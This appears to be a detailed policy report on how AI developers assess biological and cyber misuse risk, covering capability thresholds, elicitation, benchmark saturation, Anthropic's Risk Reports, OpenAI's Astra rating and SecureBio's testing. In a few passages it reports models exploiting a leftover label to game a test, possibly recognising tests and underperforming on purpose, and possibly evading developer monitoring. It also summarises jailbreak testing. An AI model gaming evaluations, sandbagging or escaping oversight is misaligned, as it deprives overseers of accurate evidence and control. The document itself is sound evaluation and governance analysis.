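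In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimate fell below the baseline. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That's possible, but Murray and colleagues also attribute the decrease to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower and more even than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

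The ransomware scenario for small businesses allowed a direct comparison between human experts and AI-simulated ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk, in places more than ten times as large. Since eight of the nine scenarios relied on simulated experts, the published increases may be far too low.

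The human answers had problems too. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Such errors compound when the factors are multiplied. If each of the four factors is 50% too high, the result is about five times what it should be.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for defenders improving their protection, sometimes with AI, that neither benchmark tests social engineering well, and that the method handles rare disasters poorly. The model also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so the results describe risk before safeguards. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

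Even an unreliable number is useful if it comes with its workings, because critics can find the step they disagree with.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method behind the cyber model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, so that developers know when they are getting close. It recommends Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. These are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as new test results arrive.

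For biology, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. Under one set of assumptions about how much AI helps science graduates, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions because there are so few past cases.

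### Why it is easier to rule a capability out

Many tests of dangerous capabilities measure one thing an attacker would need from the model. A clear failure is therefore strong evidence against the capability, but a pass shows only that the model meets that one requirement.

OpenAI says some of the automated tests it runs before releasing a model can help rule out that the model has reached a new threshold, but that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". It checks worrying results with expert red-teaming, outside advice and more expensive third-party tests.

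A model's failure on a test helps rule out a capability only if the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed. This effort, called elicitation, can include better prompts, more time, extra tools, and versions of the model that don't refuse dangerous requests. Some of OpenAI's outside cyber tests use lowered safeguards for this reason. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said its tests were meant to measure "the full extent of model capabilities".

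OpenAI's 2026 legal framework treats a single round of elicitation as only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better techniques or connect the model to better tools. A model that narrowly fails today could pass next month without further training, so developers need a safety margin. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, allowed a model to keep the lower standard of protection only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

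Test scores can therefore understate a model's abilities when they are low and overstate the danger when they are high. A weak model fails the cheap tests by a wide margin, which is enough to show that it is below the threshold. If a model passes them all, though, the developer can't show whether it is above or below the threshold without further evidence that is slow, expensive or unsafe to collect.

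### When "cannot rule out" raises the rating

OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It did this with Astra in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and continued testing, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026).

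On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the threshold. The new evidence included expert-led assessments in which the model found previously unknown flaws in well-defended software and turned them into working attacks. By then, the stricter rules had been in preparation or in force for more than three weeks.

Anthropic's evidence on biological risk has been less conclusive. It activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

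The main argument for this kind of caution is that a missing safeguard could contribute to a mass killing, while an unnecessary one annoys customers and costs money. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waits for proof may have nothing ready by the time it has that proof. The rule also gives developers a reason to test properly, since a company with poor evidence has to accept the higher rating.

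The safeguards also have drawbacks, including for defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a security team can't use the model to find a flaw in its own software, the flaw may remain unfixed for longer.

Precautionary ratings are also less informative. A High rating could mean that the developer has shown that the model has the capability, or only that the developer has run out of tests the model fails. Once a company's tests can no longer rule out the capability, every later model gets the higher rating by default. Governments and the public may then stop paying attention, especially if several years of warnings pass without a disaster.

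On balance, the case for caution is stronger when a developer chooses safeguards than when it tells the public what a model can do. A developer can protect a model as if it had crossed the threshold while saying that it doesn't know whether the model has. OpenAI did this with Astra in August, and when it changed its wording in September, readers could tell that the evidence had become stronger.

### Where the evidence runs out

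A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show which is more capable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to exploit known software flaws, so a stronger successor couldn't score higher. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, a problem called contamination, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. This deals with much of the contamination problem, but 20 tasks is a small sample and outsiders can't easily check a private test.

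The problem extends beyond cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replaced or dropped some older safety tests because recent models had saturated them. It also acknowledges that models can sometimes recognise a test, which makes good behaviour during testing weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

Trials with people don't saturate as easily, but they are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial in biology and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it finished. A poor result for last year's model can't rule out a capability in this year's. Researchers could start a trial with an unreleased model, but the company would then have to delay the release for months or publish its rating before the result came in.

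Secrecy limits the evidence further. Detailed results on biological or cyber attacks could help an attacker, so developers often publish only a summary. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament left a question on biological risk out of the main event because of concerns about dangerous information, and used a separate survey for related questions. Companies also can't fully study nuclear risk without government help, because relevant information is classified.

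Outsiders have to trust that a developer has redacted only what it needed to. Anthropic says it redacts its reports to protect public safety, privacy and intellectual property, and to comply with the law. A reader may not be able to tell whether a passage was removed for safety or to protect intellectual property.

Developers also choose most of the tests, run them, interpret the results and decide what to publish, and they have a commercial interest in the outcome. CSIS recommends regular independent evaluations, with public money for secure cyber ranges, controlled biological facilities and permanent government expertise. It wants developers to disclose enough about their methods for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse. Independent testers would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would face the same saturated tests and slow trials.

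### Anthropic's case against its old thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that these difficulties had undermined its original plan. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't a strong argument that it was high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

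Karnofsky also makes an argument about incentives, which he presents as his own view and not the company's. People understood the old policy to require very strong protection at the higher thresholds, including security against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well cross those thresholds within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection in place by then without pausing development or doing something close to it. He thought a pause could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring little public benefit, because without convincing evidence of danger it would look like a false alarm.

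Karnofsky says this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. He pushed for the change, so he has an interest in making the old policy look bad, but this is also awkward for an employee to admit about his own company's risk assessments, which makes it more believable.

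The argument applies to any grid in which the developer decides whether its own model has triggered a burdensome requirement. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that the size of the burden matters. OpenAI declared the model Critical even though this meant delays. Those delays mostly lasted weeks, while Karnofsky was worried about a pause that could last for years.

Anthropic separates the assessment of risk from the consequences. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that explains how its models' capabilities, the relevant threat models and its safeguards fit together, and gives an overall judgement of the risk. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose significant extra risk.

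Karnofsky contrasts this with a safety case. A company that must show it meets a standard before a release has a strong reason to conclude that it does. A Risk Report has no required conclusion, so it can in principle describe a high risk as high. Anthropic still recommends the older kind of safety argument for the industry as a whole.

This should make honest reporting easier, but a company that calls its own product dangerous can still expect bad publicity, worried customers and perhaps new regulation. The change also makes an honest answer less useful, because a finding of high risk no longer automatically leads to action. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

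Williams and Freund give a more favourable assessment, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published as their own view. They were initially rather negative but came to see the Risk Reports as valuable. They say that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and that covering internal models matters because a model can be dangerous before its public release. They also argue that keeping the old pause commitment, with its exception for reckless competitors, would have created a different bad incentive, because Anthropic could have avoided a pause by claiming that its model added little to the existing risk, even if that wasn't true.

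Williams and Freund mainly criticise Anthropic for still setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact, so that it will "effectively be grading its own homework". The February policy required outside review of a report only if the report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic had redacted it significantly. An outside party checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but the company could follow every procedure and still misjudge the risk. Anthropic says suitable review organisations don't exist yet. Williams and Freund reply that it could help create them by committing to work with them.

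In April 2026, Anthropic made external review somewhat easier to trigger by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request one for a Risk Report without waiting for a model to become highly capable. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps sections on how to select reviewers, what they can see and what their reviews must contain.

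## Biological and chemical misuse across the levels

The main company frameworks describe much the same progression in biological and chemical misuse. A weak model adds little to what an attacker could find in public sources. A stronger model gives real help to people with basic training who want to cause a known kind of harm. An even stronger model helps experts create new threats, and the most capable systems do most of the work themselves. Companies set their thresholds at different points in this progression.

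| What the system adds | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little beyond public information | Below High | Below both thresholds | Below the tracked level |
| Real help with known harms, for people with basic training | High | Non-novel weapons, or CB-1 | CBRN uplift level 1 is the closest |
| Help with novel harms, for experts | Critical | Novel weapons, or CB-2 | No separate level |
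| The whole process, with little human involvement | Critical, by a second route | No separate threshold | No separate level |

The capabilities in the second row would increase the number of possible attackers. In the third row, that number stays small, but the worst possible outcome becomes more severe because health agencies can stockpile treatments only for threats they know about.

Chemical weapons fall in the same grid cells as biological weapons, but a chemical can't reproduce or spread from one person to the next, which limits how far an attack can reach. All the studies below concern biology.

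### Early tests of attack planning

In the best-known early study, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), about a dozen small teams played attackers and wrote plans over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Specialists scored how workable each plan was, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

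At the time, this was decent evidence that chatbots belonged in the first row of the table. It didn't show how close they were to the second row, because a comparison of a dozen teams can detect only a very large effect. The study tested chatbots from 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports a more worrying result from a similar exercise by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the group with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% (each plus or minus 13 points), about 2.5 times as high.

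On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed its threshold for helping people who have basic training. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next set of protections. The model could therefore belong in either of the first two rows of the table, and Anthropic protected it as if it belonged in the second.

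OpenAI soon did the same with ChatGPT agent. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI decided to treat the product as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it met the definition. Two leading developers had now moved a model into the novice cell without showing that a novice could do anything dangerous with it. They lacked a trial in which beginners did physical laboratory work.

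### Novices at the bench and at the computer

The Active Site trial, mentioned earlier, came closest to filling that gap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), its full write-up, describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. LLMs (large language models, the technology behind chatbots) did not improve participants' completion of a linked sequence of tasks, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main outcome.

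With only 153 participants, the result is imprecise. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

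Exploratory analyses also showed signs of a smaller benefit. Participants with AI found it easier to start tasks and got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish in time. Such analyses are a better reason to run another trial than to assign a rating.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which helps to explain the weak result. Much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by watching and doing, so a beginner may learn more from a video of someone doing the work than from a correct written explanation. The researchers add that the usual biology benchmarks use questions that experts wrote in technical language. A novice may not know enough to ask such questions.

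The trial is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't show whether those models were safely below the novice threshold or slightly past it, and it didn't test whether they help experts. A more decisive trial would be expensive because it would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

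A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), found a large effect on computer-based work. Novices attempted eight sets of biosecurity-related problems with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet also had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

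The models alone often did better than the novices using them, presumably because some users asked poor questions or overruled good answers. This makes it harder to rule out a capability with such studies, because a more patient user, or a product that needs less steering, could get more from the same model.

The two results are compatible because the model can supply most of what a task on a computer requires, leaving the user only to pass it on, whereas the user still has to do the work in a laboratory. The novice cells in OpenAI's and Anthropic's grids describe people who end up with a real weapon, so the laboratory result is more relevant to those cells, even though it is much less precise. The computer study is better evidence that a lack of knowledge no longer holds beginners back very much.

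### Why GPT-6.2 is High and not Critical

By late 2026 developers mostly accepted that their best models belonged in the novice cell, but it was unclear whether any had reached the next one. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology in November. Its testing had changed little since GPT-6 Astra in September. For Astra, OpenAI published three results on tests of the High level, each comparing the model with a pass mark based on how human experts performed.

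| Test for the High level | Pass mark | GPT-6 Astra | Adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions about published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The adjustment matters because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. Even with the adjustment, Astra failed one of the three tests, but OpenAI still rated it High. OpenAI suspects that models are close to the maximum useful score on the other two tests, and it may retire those tests.

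For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, mostly experiments with unpublished data. The experiments pose little danger, but predicting their results serves as a proxy for the ability to design something new. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four tests. A version trained not to refuse also fell short on every test for which OpenAI reported its score.

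OpenAI says those pass marks were difficult to set, and it expects them to change. It based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It had also just dropped two older tests. In one, some versions of the model had used a label that the testers left in the software to work out how many correct answers to look for. Four failed tests are reasonable evidence that a model is below Critical, but the margin depends on these provisional pass marks.

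Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on the High-level tests and showed small net gains on the Critical ones. He worries that the model may recognise tests and deliberately underperform, which would make such results less reliable. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being evaluated, but this doesn't show that the model deliberately underperformed in biology.

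OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". They found that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything new.

That is reassuring about the model's own creativity, but it is a limited test of the Critical cell. The experts were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. OpenAI's definition is about the model helping an expert, who might supply the original idea and need the model for everything else. This is hard to test well because, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, most people who are good at attacking AI models don't know enough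 biology to judge the answers, and most biologists have little experience of attacking models. The company has paired them up for its most sophisticated exercises.

There is even less evidence about the other route to Critical, a system that does everything itself. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could run in simulation. The model had to design the work, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data over several simulated weeks, using harmless organisms. OpenAI hasn't decided what result would be worrying, so the test can't yet show whether a model has reached Critical.

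### SecureBio's independent assessment

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, provided an outside check on these ratings. It got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability.

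On SecureBio's virology test, an early version of the model scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly three points lower than the model. The model improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on two others, one on molecular biology and one on highly specialised topics. These scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

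A score nearly three times the expert baseline doesn't establish Critical capability, because the test measures whether a model can answer difficult questions. Earlier models had already beaten the experts by a wide margin without any sign that they could help create a novel threat. The result fits OpenAI's rating and mainly confirms that a lack of knowledge would not keep the model below High.

SecureBio's most important finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate filters, called classifiers, to block whatever the models fail to refuse. SecureBio switched the classifiers off for this test.

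SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. The public was never exposed to the weakness, because every version with full production safeguards refused throughout. The inner layer still matters because attackers sometimes get past classifiers and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers. Refusals also vary between releases. On a broader set of prompts in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%.

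### Anthropic's position on novel weapons

Anthropic, like OpenAI, separates non-novel weapons from novel ones. An article by gentic.news reports that, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the model met the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It introduced protective measures in response to both conclusions.

The article criticises how companies reach such conclusions. Proof that a model has crossed a threshold is hard to get, so a developer that waits for proof will tend to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. The article proposes intermediate warning levels, which a model could reach on weaker evidence. It describes the incentive fairly, but Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit perfectly, since the company added protections for a threshold it believed the model had not met. The remaining danger is that these early protections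 are weaker than Anthropic would want for a model it knew had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI is also preparing for the next level. It is developing four scenarios for novel threats and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders to identify where AI would help an attacker most. For the High level, it assumes that novices would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so refusals and account bans can cause enough friction to stop most of them. That assumption suits novices, but an expert with one hard question might need only one good answer. This is a reason to expect that safeguards designed for the novice cell won't be enough for the next one.

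### Tools that aren't chatbots

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. They are hard to place on this kind of grid because most cells describe what a model does for a person of a given skill. Novices usually can't operate a specialised tool or interpret its output, so even a very powerful tool would look harmless if judged by how much it helps them. It would mainly help experts, and only at one stage of a larger project.

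The usual safeguards don't suit design tools either. A chatbot can refuse a request that describes a harmful purpose, but a design tool typically takes in a sequence and returns a number or another sequence, and the user doesn't state a purpose. Researchers also publish many of these tools openly, so there may be no account to ban.

For these reasons, some analysts handle the tools separately. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological tools and biological data. RAND worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, on an index that rates advanced biological tools by risk. RAND has followed it with an observatory, introduced in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The index doesn't by itself specify how a government should respond when a tool moves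 up the ranking.

*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a December 2026 RAND report by Lee and five co-authors, starts from the observation that no existing mechanism ties safety measures to specific advances in these tools. Existing rules also can't respond quickly when a hazardous capability appears.

The report's "if-then" framework identifies specific hazardous capabilities a tool could have, sets a risk threshold for each, and links each to policy responses. It also includes actions for policymakers to take before a tool reaches the threshold. The framework treats each capability of each type of tool separately, so a government could respond to an advance in one kind of design without rating the whole field. In an invented example, a government might fund better ways to measure a certain hazardous property, then require a developer to screen its users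 once a tool can reliably predict that property.

Data collection may give the earliest warning of a capability. A tool can't learn to predict a biological property without many good measurements of it, so officials could start watching for the capability when someone begins collecting the relevant data. This would give them more notice than testing finished tools. It may also be their only chance to act if the makers intend to publish the tool openly, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

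This approach also has support outside the report. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured "if-then" thresholds and wanted measurable indicators instead of broad hypothetical scenarios. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Setting the thresholds is difficult, because OpenAI has trouble setting pass marks even for its own model, to which it has full access, and a regulator would have to set them for tools from many laboratories.

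The two kinds of system are also becoming less separate. SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could rebuild published biological AI models from the scientific papers that describe them. A version without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the task. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model in SecureBio's tests to generate usable protein designs within the limits of the task. If a general model can rebuild a restricted tool from its paper, restricting the tool gives less protection, and preventing misuse depends more on the general model's safeguards.

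OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for life-science research that sits between the two. OpenAI ran many of the same biological tests on it as on its main models, and offers it through trust-based access. A company that controls its own servers can restrict access this way, but the approach doesn't help with a tool that a university has already put online.

### Whether skill and materials are still the limit

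Sceptics of AI biorisk argue that information was never the main obstacle. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes biological harm as the end of a chain of stages, and having an idea and the right data are only early ones. Someone still has to do the physical work, and a model that makes one stage easier may not change the outcome if the attacker fails at another. The Active Site trial supports this view, since about 95% of the novices failed to finish even with good AI models, eight weeks and all their materials.

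A counterargument is that AI is starting to affect the physical stages too. A model that is better than most experts at troubleshooting experiments can help a beginner find out what went wrong, and automated equipment can take over some of the handling. Hattab (2026), in *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks*, argues that design tools, and language models connected to automated laboratories, speed up discovery and lower the barriers to misuse at the same time, though he accepts that the size of the effect is still disputed.

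Both sides are partly right, because the strength of the argument depends on the row of the table. Laboratory skill was clearly still a limit for novices using the models of mid-2025, and nobody has published an equally good trial of the much stronger models released since. It was never the limit for experts, so the sceptics' best evidence doesn't apply to the Critical cell. Automation could eventually remove the need for laboratory skill, but the simulation that OpenAI commissioned assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, so in the near term automation would help a state or a rich organisation more than a lone beginner.

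Better advice can make a person more competent, but it can't supply them with controlled substances. Limits on materials are therefore useful in every row of the grid, and they keep working if a model's safeguards fail, as long as suppliers apply them well. SecureBio's test of requests to evade DNA screening shows that these limits also need updating as models improve.

RAND has recommended a mix of such measures. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine, including managing access to dangerous information, restricting materials, looking for early signs of misuse and strengthening public health so that an attack is less likely to succeed. The lead author told Axios that AI capabilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

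Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if the sceptics are right. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that pathogens and toxins can already do widespread harm without AI, and advises governments to look for places to intervene along the whole process. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* that researchers had done a lot to assess the risk from chatbots and design tools, but that practical steps to reduce it remained underdeveloped.

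## Cyber misuse across the levels

OpenAI's best models reached the top of its scale in cybersecurity in September 2026, while in biology they are one level below the top. The levels have therefore been tested most thoroughly in cybersecurity.

### From public information to unknown flaws

OpenAI's legal framework has the clearest published description of the cyber levels. At Tier 1, a model is about as useful as public resources, or it gives attackers real technical help with known methods. At Tier 2, it lets small organisations attack on a large scale, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At Tier 3, it finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turns them into working attacks without human direction, or it plans and carries out a new kind of attack when given a broad goal.

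Tier 1 covers a wide range of activity. OpenAI's examples include both general questions about attack methods and coordinated campaigns against several organisations. A model may therefore be quite useful to attackers and still belong in this tier, as long as it doesn't remove any of the main limits on what they can do.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI worried that automation at the High level could multiply existing kinds of attack until they upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At the Critical level, it worried more about new kinds of attack, because defenders can't easily predict them and a single person might be able to hack military or industrial systems.

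The wording for Critical isn't quite consistent. The definition requires success against "many" well-defended systems, but the explanation describes attacks on "all software", which is closer to the stricter 2023 threshold. A model could meet the definition and be far from capable of the catastrophe the explanation describes.

Cyber ability can also make the other risks in the grid harder to control. A model that is good at breaking into computers and can work alone for a long time might get around its developer's barriers and monitoring. OpenAI warned that the company would then be less able to track and reduce every other risk.

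### How OpenAI's models reached Critical

Models were improving at cyber tasks well before 2026. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that average success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In December 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

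After only a few days of tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. OpenAI's models had gone from High to Critical in about seven months.

The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes the advanced cyber abilities of current models as part of a long trend rather than an unexpected jump. A scale with only two thresholds can hide such a trend.

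OpenAI based the Critical rating on several kinds of test. Automated tests require the model to exploit known flaws or work out how an unfamiliar program functions. In expert-led assessments, the model attacks real software in a laboratory. Irregular, an outside security lab, also ran its own tests without access to the public internet. The table compares some of the results OpenAI published for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it rated High.

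| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attacks with many steps, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

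Better models could still score higher on some tests. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 challenges that gives no credit for partial progress.

The expert-led assessments match the definition of Critical most closely. OpenAI gave Astra two widely used, well-defended products and a goal. Experts supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the first product after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded against the second product within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers and withheld the details.

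Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra's successes included finding serious, previously unknown flaws in several kinds of real product, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether Astra meets the definition therefore depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened". Two products in OpenAI's own laboratory are not many, and Irregular's tests are broader but do not include the strongest defences. OpenAI's reading is reasonable for deciding how carefully to guard a model, but less convincing as proof that Astra can break into most well-defended systems.

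### The conditions of release

OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards around three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI considered whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needed.

The public got a restricted version of Astra. OpenAI first gave access for advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Defenders often need to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, it fully completed 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

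OpenAI also tested whether attackers could get past the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts that other AI models had written for this test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test did not include the separate filters and monitoring that protect the public version. Four outside companies then attacked the model with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which the company took steps to block.

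An attacker can try again after a refusal, so a rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. The filters and account bans have to make repeated attempts slow and risky. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type and aims to make them hard to find. Attackers may also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests across several accounts, which is harder to detect than a single bad prompt.

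### Where Google and Anthropic stand

Google has a single critical level for cyber, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, its risk modelling focuses on how far a model could reduce the cost of such attacks. Cost is a useful measure because it covers both of OpenAI's concerns. A model can make an old attack cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, or make a rare and difficult one affordable for a small group.

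Google used to test for autonomy separately from uplift. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's review of AI companies, records that a Google model reached neither the uplift level nor the autonomy level, though it crossed the alert threshold for uplift. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as reporting that Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro and also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

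Google has since released stronger models and put more emphasis on who can use them. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access programme. Later in October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced Google's strongest model and described its cybersecurity capabilities as state of the art. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that cyber defenders got access before other users. This suggests that Google considers the model's abilities sensitive, but it doesn't establish the model's capability level, since Google had also applied cyber safeguards to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was below the critical level.

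Anthropic can give a Claude model a cyber rating under its compliance framework, but not under its voluntary policy. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that Anthropic tracked cyber without a formal threshold, and the company removed references to this tracking in 2026. Despite having no formal threshold, Anthropic worked with an outside lab on the tests for *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), using tasks that ranged from short puzzles to simulated networks. They found that Claude Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when an attempt failed.

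### Why evidence builds up faster than in biology

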